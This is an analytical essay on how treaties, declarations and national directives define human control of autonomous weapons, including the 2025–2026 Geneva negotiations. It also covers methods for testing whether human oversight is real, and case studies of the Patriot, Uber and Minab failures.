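Military AI has no regulator like the DMV. Many governments have instead promised to use it "responsibly". The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023, and another followed in Seoul in 2024. The first summit ended with a "call to action" that the scholars Tobias Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin described as "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures".

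The United States launched a more detailed document at the same summit, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Several of its ten measures match what supporters of lifecycle oversight want.

| What states should do | What each state decides for itself |
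|---|---|
| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses "effectively and appropriately" | Which uses count and how much oversight is enough |
| Train people to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias | Whether anyone tests the results of the training |
| Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | How broad a use may be |
| Test systems rigorously across their whole life cycle | The pass mark, and who does the testing |
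| Make methods, data and documents auditable by "relevant defense personnel" | Whether anyone outside the armed forces may see them |
| Provide safeguards, such as a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves | Whether a weapon out of radio contact needs one |

An army that took these measures seriously might well have discovered the drone's problem with bulldozers. However, MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* reports that the State Department described the measures as "non-legally binding guidelines". The declaration creates no body to inspect or punish anyone. Endorsing states promise to carry out the measures and publish "appropriate information" about their progress, but each state judges what is appropriate. The declaration also doesn't require human control over individual attacks, prohibit any weapon, mention nuclear weapons or offer victims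 compensation.

The declaration calls for military AI to be accountable, including through use within "a responsible human chain of command and control". This identifies the people who should answer for its use but no outside body that could judge them. If the bulldozer driver's family asked for the test records, the ministry could refuse and still say it was following the declaration, since its own staff can audit the records.

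The economic case for replacing control with accountability is also weak here. If foreign civilians could get compensation in only one case in twenty, the testing in the earlier calculation would save an army €4,000 instead of €80,000. Armies have other reasons to avoid killing civilians, including their own laws, their reputation and their officers' consciences. Those reasons may be strong, but they vary between armies and are weakest where a government can keep its strikes secret.

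Opinio Juris' *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain*, a post from after the Hague summit, argues that the word "responsible" is so vague that states can define it to suit themselves. It warns that voluntary promises may weaken efforts to agree on binding rules by letting states "appear as though they are doing something". Elke Schwarz, a speaker at the summit, argued that responsibility should include deciding when not to use AI at all.

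Defenders of the declaration can reply that a modest promise from states with powerful armies may change more than a strict treaty those states refuse to sign. The post accepts that declarations could be good first steps towards common standards. Legislators and journalists can quote the promises back to a government that breaks them. The declaration is therefore useful where legislators can demand records and dismiss ministers, but it is a poor substitute for control in a state where nobody can do either.

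### When accountability is enough

Accountability can replace much of the direct control over a warehouse robot that sometimes crushes parcels. The customer notices the damage, the warehouse can easily pay, and a refund covers most of the loss. The warehouse also knows far better than an inspector how tightly the robot should grip, so nobody needs to approve each parcel or write a rule about grip strength.

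For replacement to work this well, several things have to be true:

- The accountable party knows how the system fails and can change it.
- The people it harms can find out who is accountable and prove their case.
- The party can pay the full cost, or has an insurer that rewards precautions.
- Money can repair most of the harm.

Driverless taxis meet the first of these conditions and often the next two, but compensation cannot undo a death. A company's accountability can therefore replace a human driver only if someone outside the company can also see the near misses and stop the service before anyone is killed. That outsider should not lose money when the service stops, and needs data that the company cannot withhold.

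The armed drone may not meet the first condition, because the commander answers for software that only the manufacturer can change. The drone's victims are usually foreigners, the evidence is often secret, and the harm is death. Punishing the commander more severely would not change any of this. An army that wants to rely on accountability for such a weapon would first have to give investigators its records, give victims a way to claim compensation, and give someone outside the chain of command the power to ground the drones after a near miss.

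## Writing human control into rules for autonomous weapons

States could write such safeguards into a treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, and in 2026 they argued at length over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". The argument over word order reflected a disagreement about whether an officer must be able to stop a drone or need only think carefully before launching it.

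### A forum where one state can block the rest

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a clause, the clause would survive only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, objections tend to come from the same few governments, so drafters need wording that the most reluctant of them will accept.

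In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could be a binding treaty or a political declaration. The group met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, who kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of that text by August 2026, which is just over half and enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

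Supporters value the consensus rule because it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, South Africa and South Korea both warned against splitting the work between forums. Willing states could write a stricter treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines, but it would not bind states that did not join.

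### The December 2025 draft

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has five parts. Part I describes these systems as combinations of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if a person sets its target parameters, so the drone in the bulldozer example counts even though the officer told it to look for tanks. Part II affirms that existing law applies to such weapons and that it binds states and people, "not machines". Parts III to V set out the duties.

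| Clause | What it asks | What it means for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| III.1–3 | No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or have effects that users cannot anticipate and limit; no attacks on civilians | The officer may not send it over a building site if nothing there would keep it from hitting bulldozers |
| III.4 | No making, buying, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except a few for training and countermeasures | Little, because the drone has lawful uses |
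| III.5–6 | Lawful use only, for which "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | How much control depends on the setting |
| III.7A | A responsible chain of command, a person who assesses the legal obligations, and regard for ethics | Somebody has to assess the mission, though not necessarily each strike |
| III.7B | Limits on the scale of the operation, including target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Tanks only, two hours, the ten-kilometre square, five attacks |
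| III.7C | No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | It may not learn its way to a wider list of targets |
| III.7D | Timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | A timer can take the place of the radio |
| III.7E | A defined perimeter and military objects only | The same square, with no civilian targets |
| III.8 | Attention to all of these in design, development and use | Engineers have to plan for the limits |
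| IV.1–2 | Legal reviews of new weapons, and of changes that significantly affect targeting | The update that raised errors on bulldozers would need a review |
| IV.3–4 | Control across the lifecycle, realistic testing, and training | Testers should try it against construction machinery |
| IV.5–6 | Measures against biased data and automation bias | Operators should learn when not to trust the word "tank" |
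| V.1–2 | Accountability of states and individuals, which nobody can transfer to machines | The officer cannot blame the software |
| V.3 | Understandable screens, guidance and training | The operator needs a picture clear enough to show the blade |
| V.4–5 | Steps to prevent and suppress violations, and internal investigation of incidents | The army has to look into the strike |

The draft contains all three accounts of control. The operating limits that Wood relies on are in part III, lifecycle oversight is in part IV, and assigned accountability is in part V. A delegation that believed in only one of these accounts could find it in the draft and tolerate the other two.

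The duties differ in strength, however. States "must" ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents, but the measures in III.7 and part IV are ones they "should" take. The draft therefore presents accountability as a legal obligation, while the limit on the number of attacks is only advice.

Even the accountability clauses have gaps. People remain accountable "for their decisions", so a strike can be nobody's fault if every decision behind it was reasonable, as with the strike on the farmer's tractor near the reflective sheeting. The investigations are also "internal", so an army can investigate itself.

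### Turning the phrase round

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was ambiguous from the start. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether it meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. By July 2026 the draft had dropped "context-appropriate" and required "human judgement and control". At the final session, which began on 31 August, In den Bosch proposed "control and human judgement" instead. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations thought much depended on the order of the words.

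Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase could suggest "a form of ongoing human control over the operation of the system", whereas people might exercise judgement when designing the system, setting its operating limits or planning a mission. Britain agreed, arguing that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law.

Pakistan objected that if "human" describes only the judgement, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Finland soon gave an example of this reading. Its delegate said that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off an attack, but that in an autonomous weapon the "onboard intelligence and self-control of the system" could still abort it. That may be a useful safety feature, but it would not stop an attack if the software had classified a bulldozer as a tank with high confidence.

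Norway regarded the old phrase, "human judgement and control", as "already a major concession". It was sceptical of reversing the two terms, but would consider doing so if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the meaning of human control. China wanted human control to be the core of the provision and could support returning to the old order. But it objected to the limits on duration and area, and was concerned that the clause on mission parameters would rule out reliable advance authorisation. A government can therefore favour strong wording on human control while resisting the limits that would put it into practice.

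### Care or capacity

The next sentence of the chair's proposal was at least as contentious. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that using the weapon will be lawful. Pakistan argued that this determination could then become a substitute for control. A state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith before launch that its weapon would comply with the law, even if it could not constrain what the weapon did afterwards.

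Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a person has only seconds to react. Norway read the Irish wording more narrowly. On its reading, someone must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law requires one, but nobody has to supervise the weapon constantly. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care in the law of armed conflict, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

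In the earlier case of the tank crew that surrenders during the drone's second hour, an officer who judged the mission carefully before launch has done enough under the chair's proposal. Ireland's proposal requires that somebody be able to call the drone off, which nobody can do because the radio is dead.

Pakistan said that "Care is a standard of conduct and capacity is something different". A court or a superior can hold the officer accountable for the care taken, but whether the crew survives depends on capacity. The American delegation had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" in March, and on Pakistan's analysis a commander could meet that standard with a weapon that nobody was able to stop.

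Singapore's objection is convincing for a ship's gun that has seconds to shoot down a missile, but much less so for a drone that searches for two hours, because a person has time to intervene if the link works. A rule could require the capacity to intervene only where a person would have time to use it, which is close to what Norway had in mind.

The chair's proposal also removed the number of engagements from the list of limits, leaving target types, duration and area. Denmark welcomed this, but Norway and Nigeria wanted the number restored. Norway argued that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of attacks is a practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended.

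### The report of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the last day of the session. Paragraph 25 covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) compares this with earlier drafts, which used the phrase "functionally integrated" for the components. The old wording would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording might include parts of a loose network of sensors and computers merely because they could help find a target, so states might have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

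Before adoption, the chair, In den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the paragraph, at a meeting transcribed by the United Nations. Whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as tanks, is covered. In den Bosch distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have selected. Amoroso and Tamburrini made a similar distinction between a Brimstone missile searching a kill box and a salvo fired at one column of tanks.

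On 3 September, In den Bosch explained several changes to the draft, according to a United Nations transcript. Delegations described others the following week. Together, these changes show what the text lost between December and September.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", exercised directly or indirectly |
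| Law to comply with | "International law, in particular" international humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Missing, according to France |
| Changes the system makes to its own mission | Not without human intervention | Limits missing, according to France |
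| Capabilities and limitations | States should ensure that people understand them | It must be possible to understand the weapon's use and effects |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Missing, according to Panama |

The chair removed the whole clause on making and transferring weapons because some delegations could not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. He left the clause for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

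The treatment of mission parameters seems to have changed in the last hours before the report was adopted. Shortly before adoption, Turkey said that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system's changes to mission parameters among the subjects the report did not cover. Paragraph 36 had been one of the more practical parts of the text because it turned the general requirement of control into measures. Italy thought the adopted report still contained such measures, but Panama complained that some of the practical guidance on applying control had gone.

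The loss of the clause on modified weapons is a serious setback for supporters of lifecycle oversight, because an update like the drone's can invalidate the findings of the original legal review. The American delegation said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications, so the subject may come up again.

Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The United States proposed the reference to law "applicable in armed conflict", and Israel counted the United States among the states that saw the list of control measures as optional tools. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. These positions are consistent with the changes, but the records do not show who demanded each deletion.

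### Four readings of the same words

States can accept the same report and still interpret it differently. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also took each "must" to reflect only a state's existing obligations. On this reading, the report would hardly change what an army may do.

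During the debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This is still a strict requirement, because users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, and the ICRC treats the practical measures as a minimum. In its working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) also supported requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

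The ICRC (2026) wants a future treaty to include two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would allow attacks only on things that are military "by nature", such as tanks, and not on things that become military through their use or location, such as a barn where soldiers are sleeping. The second rule would reduce mistakes caused by changing circumstances, because a tank stays military while the soldiers may leave the barn before the weapon arrives. It would not prevent software from mistaking a bulldozer for a tank.

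Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegations to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The delegations did not do so in the final phrase, though France and Italy understood the report to mean control by people. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

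Stop Killer Robots holds that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. In March it added that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key part of that control, so it welcomed the clause on understandable screens and training. Panama similarly argued that without human control, it would be hard to determine who was legally responsible for a war crime. The report partly supports them, since it requires both control and accountability. But it does not make accountability depend on control, so a state can hold a commander accountable for launching a drone that nobody could have recalled.

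The Red Cross's reading seems the most useful of these because it lets an officer check before launch whether the effects will stay within lawful limits in that place during those hours. Turkey is right that nobody agreed to constant supervision, but an officer can't tell from its reading how much control is enough.

### The mandate of November 2026

The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the report. A bloc of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Talks on that proposal collapsed on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations.

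Press accounts differ on who was to blame. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. In September the American delegation had called for a multi-year mandate, with more meetings and subgroups for legal and technical questions.

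The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must now draft an instrument, where previously they had only to agree on elements it might contain. But the parties have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and any of them can still block it in 2028. The drafters also have to decide whether to restore the missing clauses and whether "control" includes being able to stop a weapon after launch.

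Panama had warned in September that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate might repeat the last ten years, and suggested limiting a group without that mandate to five days of meetings a year. Its doubt is reasonable, because the states that disagreed about capacity in September will disagree about it again. The drafting has still had some value, because Russia and the United States have both accepted a text that calls for control and human judgement, and other governments can now ask them how their weapons meet it.

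### Directive 3000.09

A country can adopt a national rule without any other country's consent. The American directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves out "control". Like "context-appropriate", the word "appropriate" lets the required amount vary with the weapon and the place. A commander can exercise judgement entirely before launch, while control suggests some influence over what happens afterwards. The United States rejected "human control" in March, and may have found the adopted Geneva phrase easier to accept because it does not put "human" directly before "control".

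The directive's engineering requirements are stricter than its central phrase suggests. Under the version in force in 2022, a weapon had to complete its attacks within a time that matched the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or ask the operator before continuing (Congressional Research Service, 2022). It also had to be robust enough to minimise unintended attacks and to keep unauthorised people from taking control. If its operating state changed, for instance through machine learning, it had to be tested again. The retesting requirement would have caught the drone's faulty update, and it covers the subject on which the Geneva group ran out of time.

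A national rule is weak in that the government can rewrite it alone. A June 2026 order called for revising the directive, so anyone relying on its wording needs to check which version is in force. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Defense Department should instead adopt meaningful human control of AI. That would bring the term "control" into American policy, but the department would still have to define it, and the Geneva debate shows how much the definition can leave out.

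### What Washington and Beijing reportedly agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In China's account, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

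These two versions differ in the same way as the Geneva drafts. A person can be *involved* in a decision by approving a plan the day before or glancing at a recommendation for a few seconds. *Control* requires more, but China's objections in Geneva suggest that it may not mean limits on time and area. The reported understanding is broader than the Geneva report in one respect, because "military decisions" could include choosing targets with software as well as firing autonomous weapons. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the understanding.

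### One drone under eight wordings

This comparison of the wordings assumes conditions that favor the drone. The army has tested and reviewed it. The officer has chosen a square of desert with no building work, the software cannot change its own limits, and the drone shuts down after two hours. The radio fails after one hour, and ten minutes later the drone finds a tank.

| Wording | May it fire? | Reason |
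|---|---|---|
| Article 36's proposal of 2013 | No | No person started this individual attack |
| December 2025 draft | Yes | The officer limited the mission, and the timer can replace a recall signal |
| Chair's proposal, "provided they determine" | Yes | The officer judged the attack lawful before launch |
| Ireland's proposal | Probably not | Nobody can act on a new judgement |
| Adopted report | Probably yes | People may exercise control indirectly |
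| The Red Cross's proposed additions | Probably yes | A tank is military by nature, and the officer has limited the effects |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | A commander used appropriate judgement, and the attack stays within the planned time |
| Reported US-China understanding | Probably yes | A person was involved in the decision to launch |

If the square were instead in a town with a building site, and the officer knew that the software confuses bulldozers with tanks, the December draft would forbid the flight unless the officer could limit its effects by some other means. The directive would not permit the attack either, because American forces also have to follow the law of armed conflict. Most of these wordings regulate the use of a weapon more than the weapon itself, so moving the same drone to a different place can change whether its use is allowed.

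The wordings again lead to different results if the tank's crew surrenders after the radio fails. Under most of them, the test would be what a careful person could have expected at launch, and the officer might pass it. Ireland's would have required the army to deal with the possibility beforehand, for example by making the drone hold fire whenever it loses contact. That would protect the crew, but an enemy could then stop the drone from firing by jamming its radio, which helps explain why armies resist the rule.

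## Checking whether human control existed

A rule that requires human control is only useful if someone can find out whether the control exists. An inspector can test for it while a system is in service. After a failure, an investigator has to work out from logs, orders and interviews whether it existed, often against the wishes of the people who have that evidence.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. It makes sense to start with the checklist, because the experiment is unnecessary if the system has no stop button.

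### Crick's three tests

Crick proposes three tests of whether human involvement is real: controllability, authority and contestability. If a system fails any of them, a person may appear to be in charge when the organisation has in effect handed the decision to the machine. Crick's account of what oversight needs suggests what an inspector should look for in each test.

*Controllability* concerns what people can do with the information, knowledge, time and technical means they have. At a welfare agency, an inspector could ask an official to reverse a wrong decision and time how long the claimant's payment takes to change.

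*Authority* is what the agency lets its officials do. The inspector could read the agency's rules and productivity targets, then find the last five officials who overruled the software and ask what happened to them.

*Contestability* means that a person affected by a decision has notice of it, reasons for it, a way to challenge it and a remedy. To test this, the inspector could submit a complaint about a known error, such as a file that mixes up two people with the same name, and see whether anyone corrects it.

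The third test, contestability, is hard to apply to weapons. The bulldozer driver cannot contest the attack before it happens, so it can be contested only afterwards, through an inquiry or a claim. An army therefore has to do better on the first two tests than a welfare agency.

None of the three tests directly measures the reviewer's state of mind. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. It also argues that meeting these conditions amounts to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If that is right, a test showing that well-meaning reviewers lacked access to the relevant facts is also evidence that they are not to blame.

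Organisations often assume that these conditions are met. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists common assumptions about oversight that it considers too optimistic, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. An inspector can check whether each assumption holds.

### Planting errors

To measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, an inspector can give them some mistakes to catch:

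1. Experts recheck a random sample of the system's outputs without seeing its answers. If they find 10 errors in 500 decisions, the error rate is about 2%, or 200 in 10,000.
2. The inspector prepares cases with known errors, modelled on real ones, and mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary work. Nobody tells the reviewers which cases they are.
3. A separate check stops any planted decision from taking effect outside the test.
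4. The inspector records how many planted errors the reviewers catch, whether their corrections go through, and how many correct decisions they overturn.

If the reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors, and real errors are as easy to spot, they will catch about 80 of the 200 real errors and miss about 120.

That condition may not hold, because planted errors are likely to be easier to catch than real ones. Someone has to know about a type of mistake to plant it, so an army that had never thought about bulldozers would not put one in the test. If reviewers catch only 20% of the real errors, 160 get through. The random recheck in the first step partly helps, because it can find errors that nobody had imagined.

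A small test also gives an imprecise estimate. If the 40% came from catching 20 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. Between about 90 and 145 real errors could then be getting through, and that range leaves out any uncertainty about the 200.

To show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 90% of errors, an inspector needs to plant 29 errors, and the reviewers must catch all of them. Reviewers with a true detection rate of exactly 90% would catch all 29 only about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), and reviewers with a lower rate would do so even less often. With 28 errors the figure is 5.2%, slightly above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. An inspector who wants to allow one miss has to plan for 46 planted errors from the start.

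| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Planted errors needed, all caught | Real errors that could still get through, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | Up to about 20 |
| At least 95% | 59 | Up to about 10 |
| At least 99% | 299 | Up to about 2 |

These figures depend on each catch being independent, and they describe only the team as a whole. If ten reviewers share 29 planted errors, each sees about three, which is too few to identify a reviewer who approves everything. The planted errors should also be rare. Adding 29 to 10,000 decisions barely changes how often reviewers see a mistake, but putting all 29 into one afternoon would make them suspicious. The flight-simulator studies of automation bias had a similar limitation, since the aid failed about a dozen times in a session.

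An army could run the same test on its target reviews. During an exercise, it could add a hospital to the target list with an old record that describes the building as a barracks, and see whether anyone removes the hospital from the list.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The rate at which people override the system is as ambiguous as the loan officers' 98% agreement with the credit score, but organisations may prefer to report it because the logs already contain it. In each row below, reviewers override 80 of 10,000 decisions, or 0.8%.

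| Situation | Errors by the system | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, perfect reviewers | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| The system in the example | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| Reviewers who override at random | 200 | About 2 | About 198 |

An agency that points to its 80 overrides as proof of control may employ the people in the last row.

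The override rate becomes informative once the inspector also knows how often the system errs. If the system makes 200 errors and reviewers override only 80 decisions, at least 120 errors got through. This calculation doesn't require planted errors, but it gives only a minimum, because some of the 80 overrides may have been mistakes.

### Four questions after a failure

After a failure, investigators can ask which limits applied, who oversaw them, who could have intervened and who was accountable for the result. It is useful to ask the same questions about the Patriot losses of 2003, the Uber crash of 2018 and the Minab strike of 2026 because they involve very different machines.

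A single case can disprove a general claim. One death with an operator in the driver's seat refutes the claim that an operator guarantees safety. But cases cannot show how often control fails, because nobody investigates thousands of uneventful journeys with the same care. They also cannot prove that a missing safeguard would have worked. Investigators know the outcome, so a warning that looks obvious to them may have been one of hundreds at the time.

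### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can detect, classify and fire at incoming missiles and aircraft with very little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

Patriot crews could fire only at certain kinds of target, which should have protected the Tornado. But the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. A British board of inquiry found the classification criteria too broad, since they covered missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably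 failed too.

Oversight from higher command was weak. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew therefore had the power to prevent the deaths but little reason to think they should use it.

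The second loss shows a different failure, in which an officer's order led to a launch that the officer didn't intend. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a Patriot radar displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready" as preparation. But the system was in automatic-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit the F/A-18. An inspector could have found this problem beforehand by asking the crew what would happen if they brought the launchers to "ready" in that mode.

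The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very rare misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually. The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

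On accountability, both bodies explained what had gone wrong and recommended changes, but neither was a court, and the British board could not discipline an American crew.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

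The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier path, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

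The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and by then it could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. So the company had chosen to rely on the operator instead of limits that might have saved Herzberg.

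Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This is an important difference from the drone operator with a blurred picture. Vasquez had a clear task and working brakes, so some blame is fair.

But Uber had made that inattention more likely by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. It was also in a good position to notice the inattention, because it had cameras pointing at its operators, but it seldom reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

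A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the company settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Of those involved, only Vasquez, who had the least say over the car's design, was convicted of a crime. This looks like a moral crumple zone, although Vasquez had more control than the term usually implies.

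### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Much of the public account therefore comes from unnamed officials.

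Independent researchers have established the main physical facts. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* analysed more than 30 satellite images, which show that the school was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but that by 2016 it was walled off from the compound and had its own gates. A satellite image taken at 10:23 that morning shows the school undamaged. Later images show half the building destroyed and at least 12 structures in the compound damaged, the nearest about 74 metres from the school.

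The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Video shows what is very likely a Tomahawk hitting the compound, and only American forces used Tomahawks in this war. However, Amnesty International could not confirm which weapon hit the school itself. The death toll is less certain. Iranian authorities and state media have reported between 156 and 182 deaths, most of them children, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check these figures.

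The explanation for the strike rests mainly on press reports. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had reportedly created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives a similar account, citing two sources who spoke to CNN. This explanation is more credible because several news organisations reported it, but they may have relied on some of the same officials.

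### The four questions at Minab

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on schools that are not military objectives, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said the building would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If so, the platform let officers proceed without rechecking. It could instead have blocked every target based on old intelligence until a named person confirmed it, though this would have meant fewer targets on the first day.

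Oversight seems to have failed years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. People later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. More reviewers would not have helped much if they had all read the same outdated entry.

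Many people could have intervened. Albergotti explains that reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this one. An internet search could have revealed the school. Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether they did, though a former senior intelligence official thought skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

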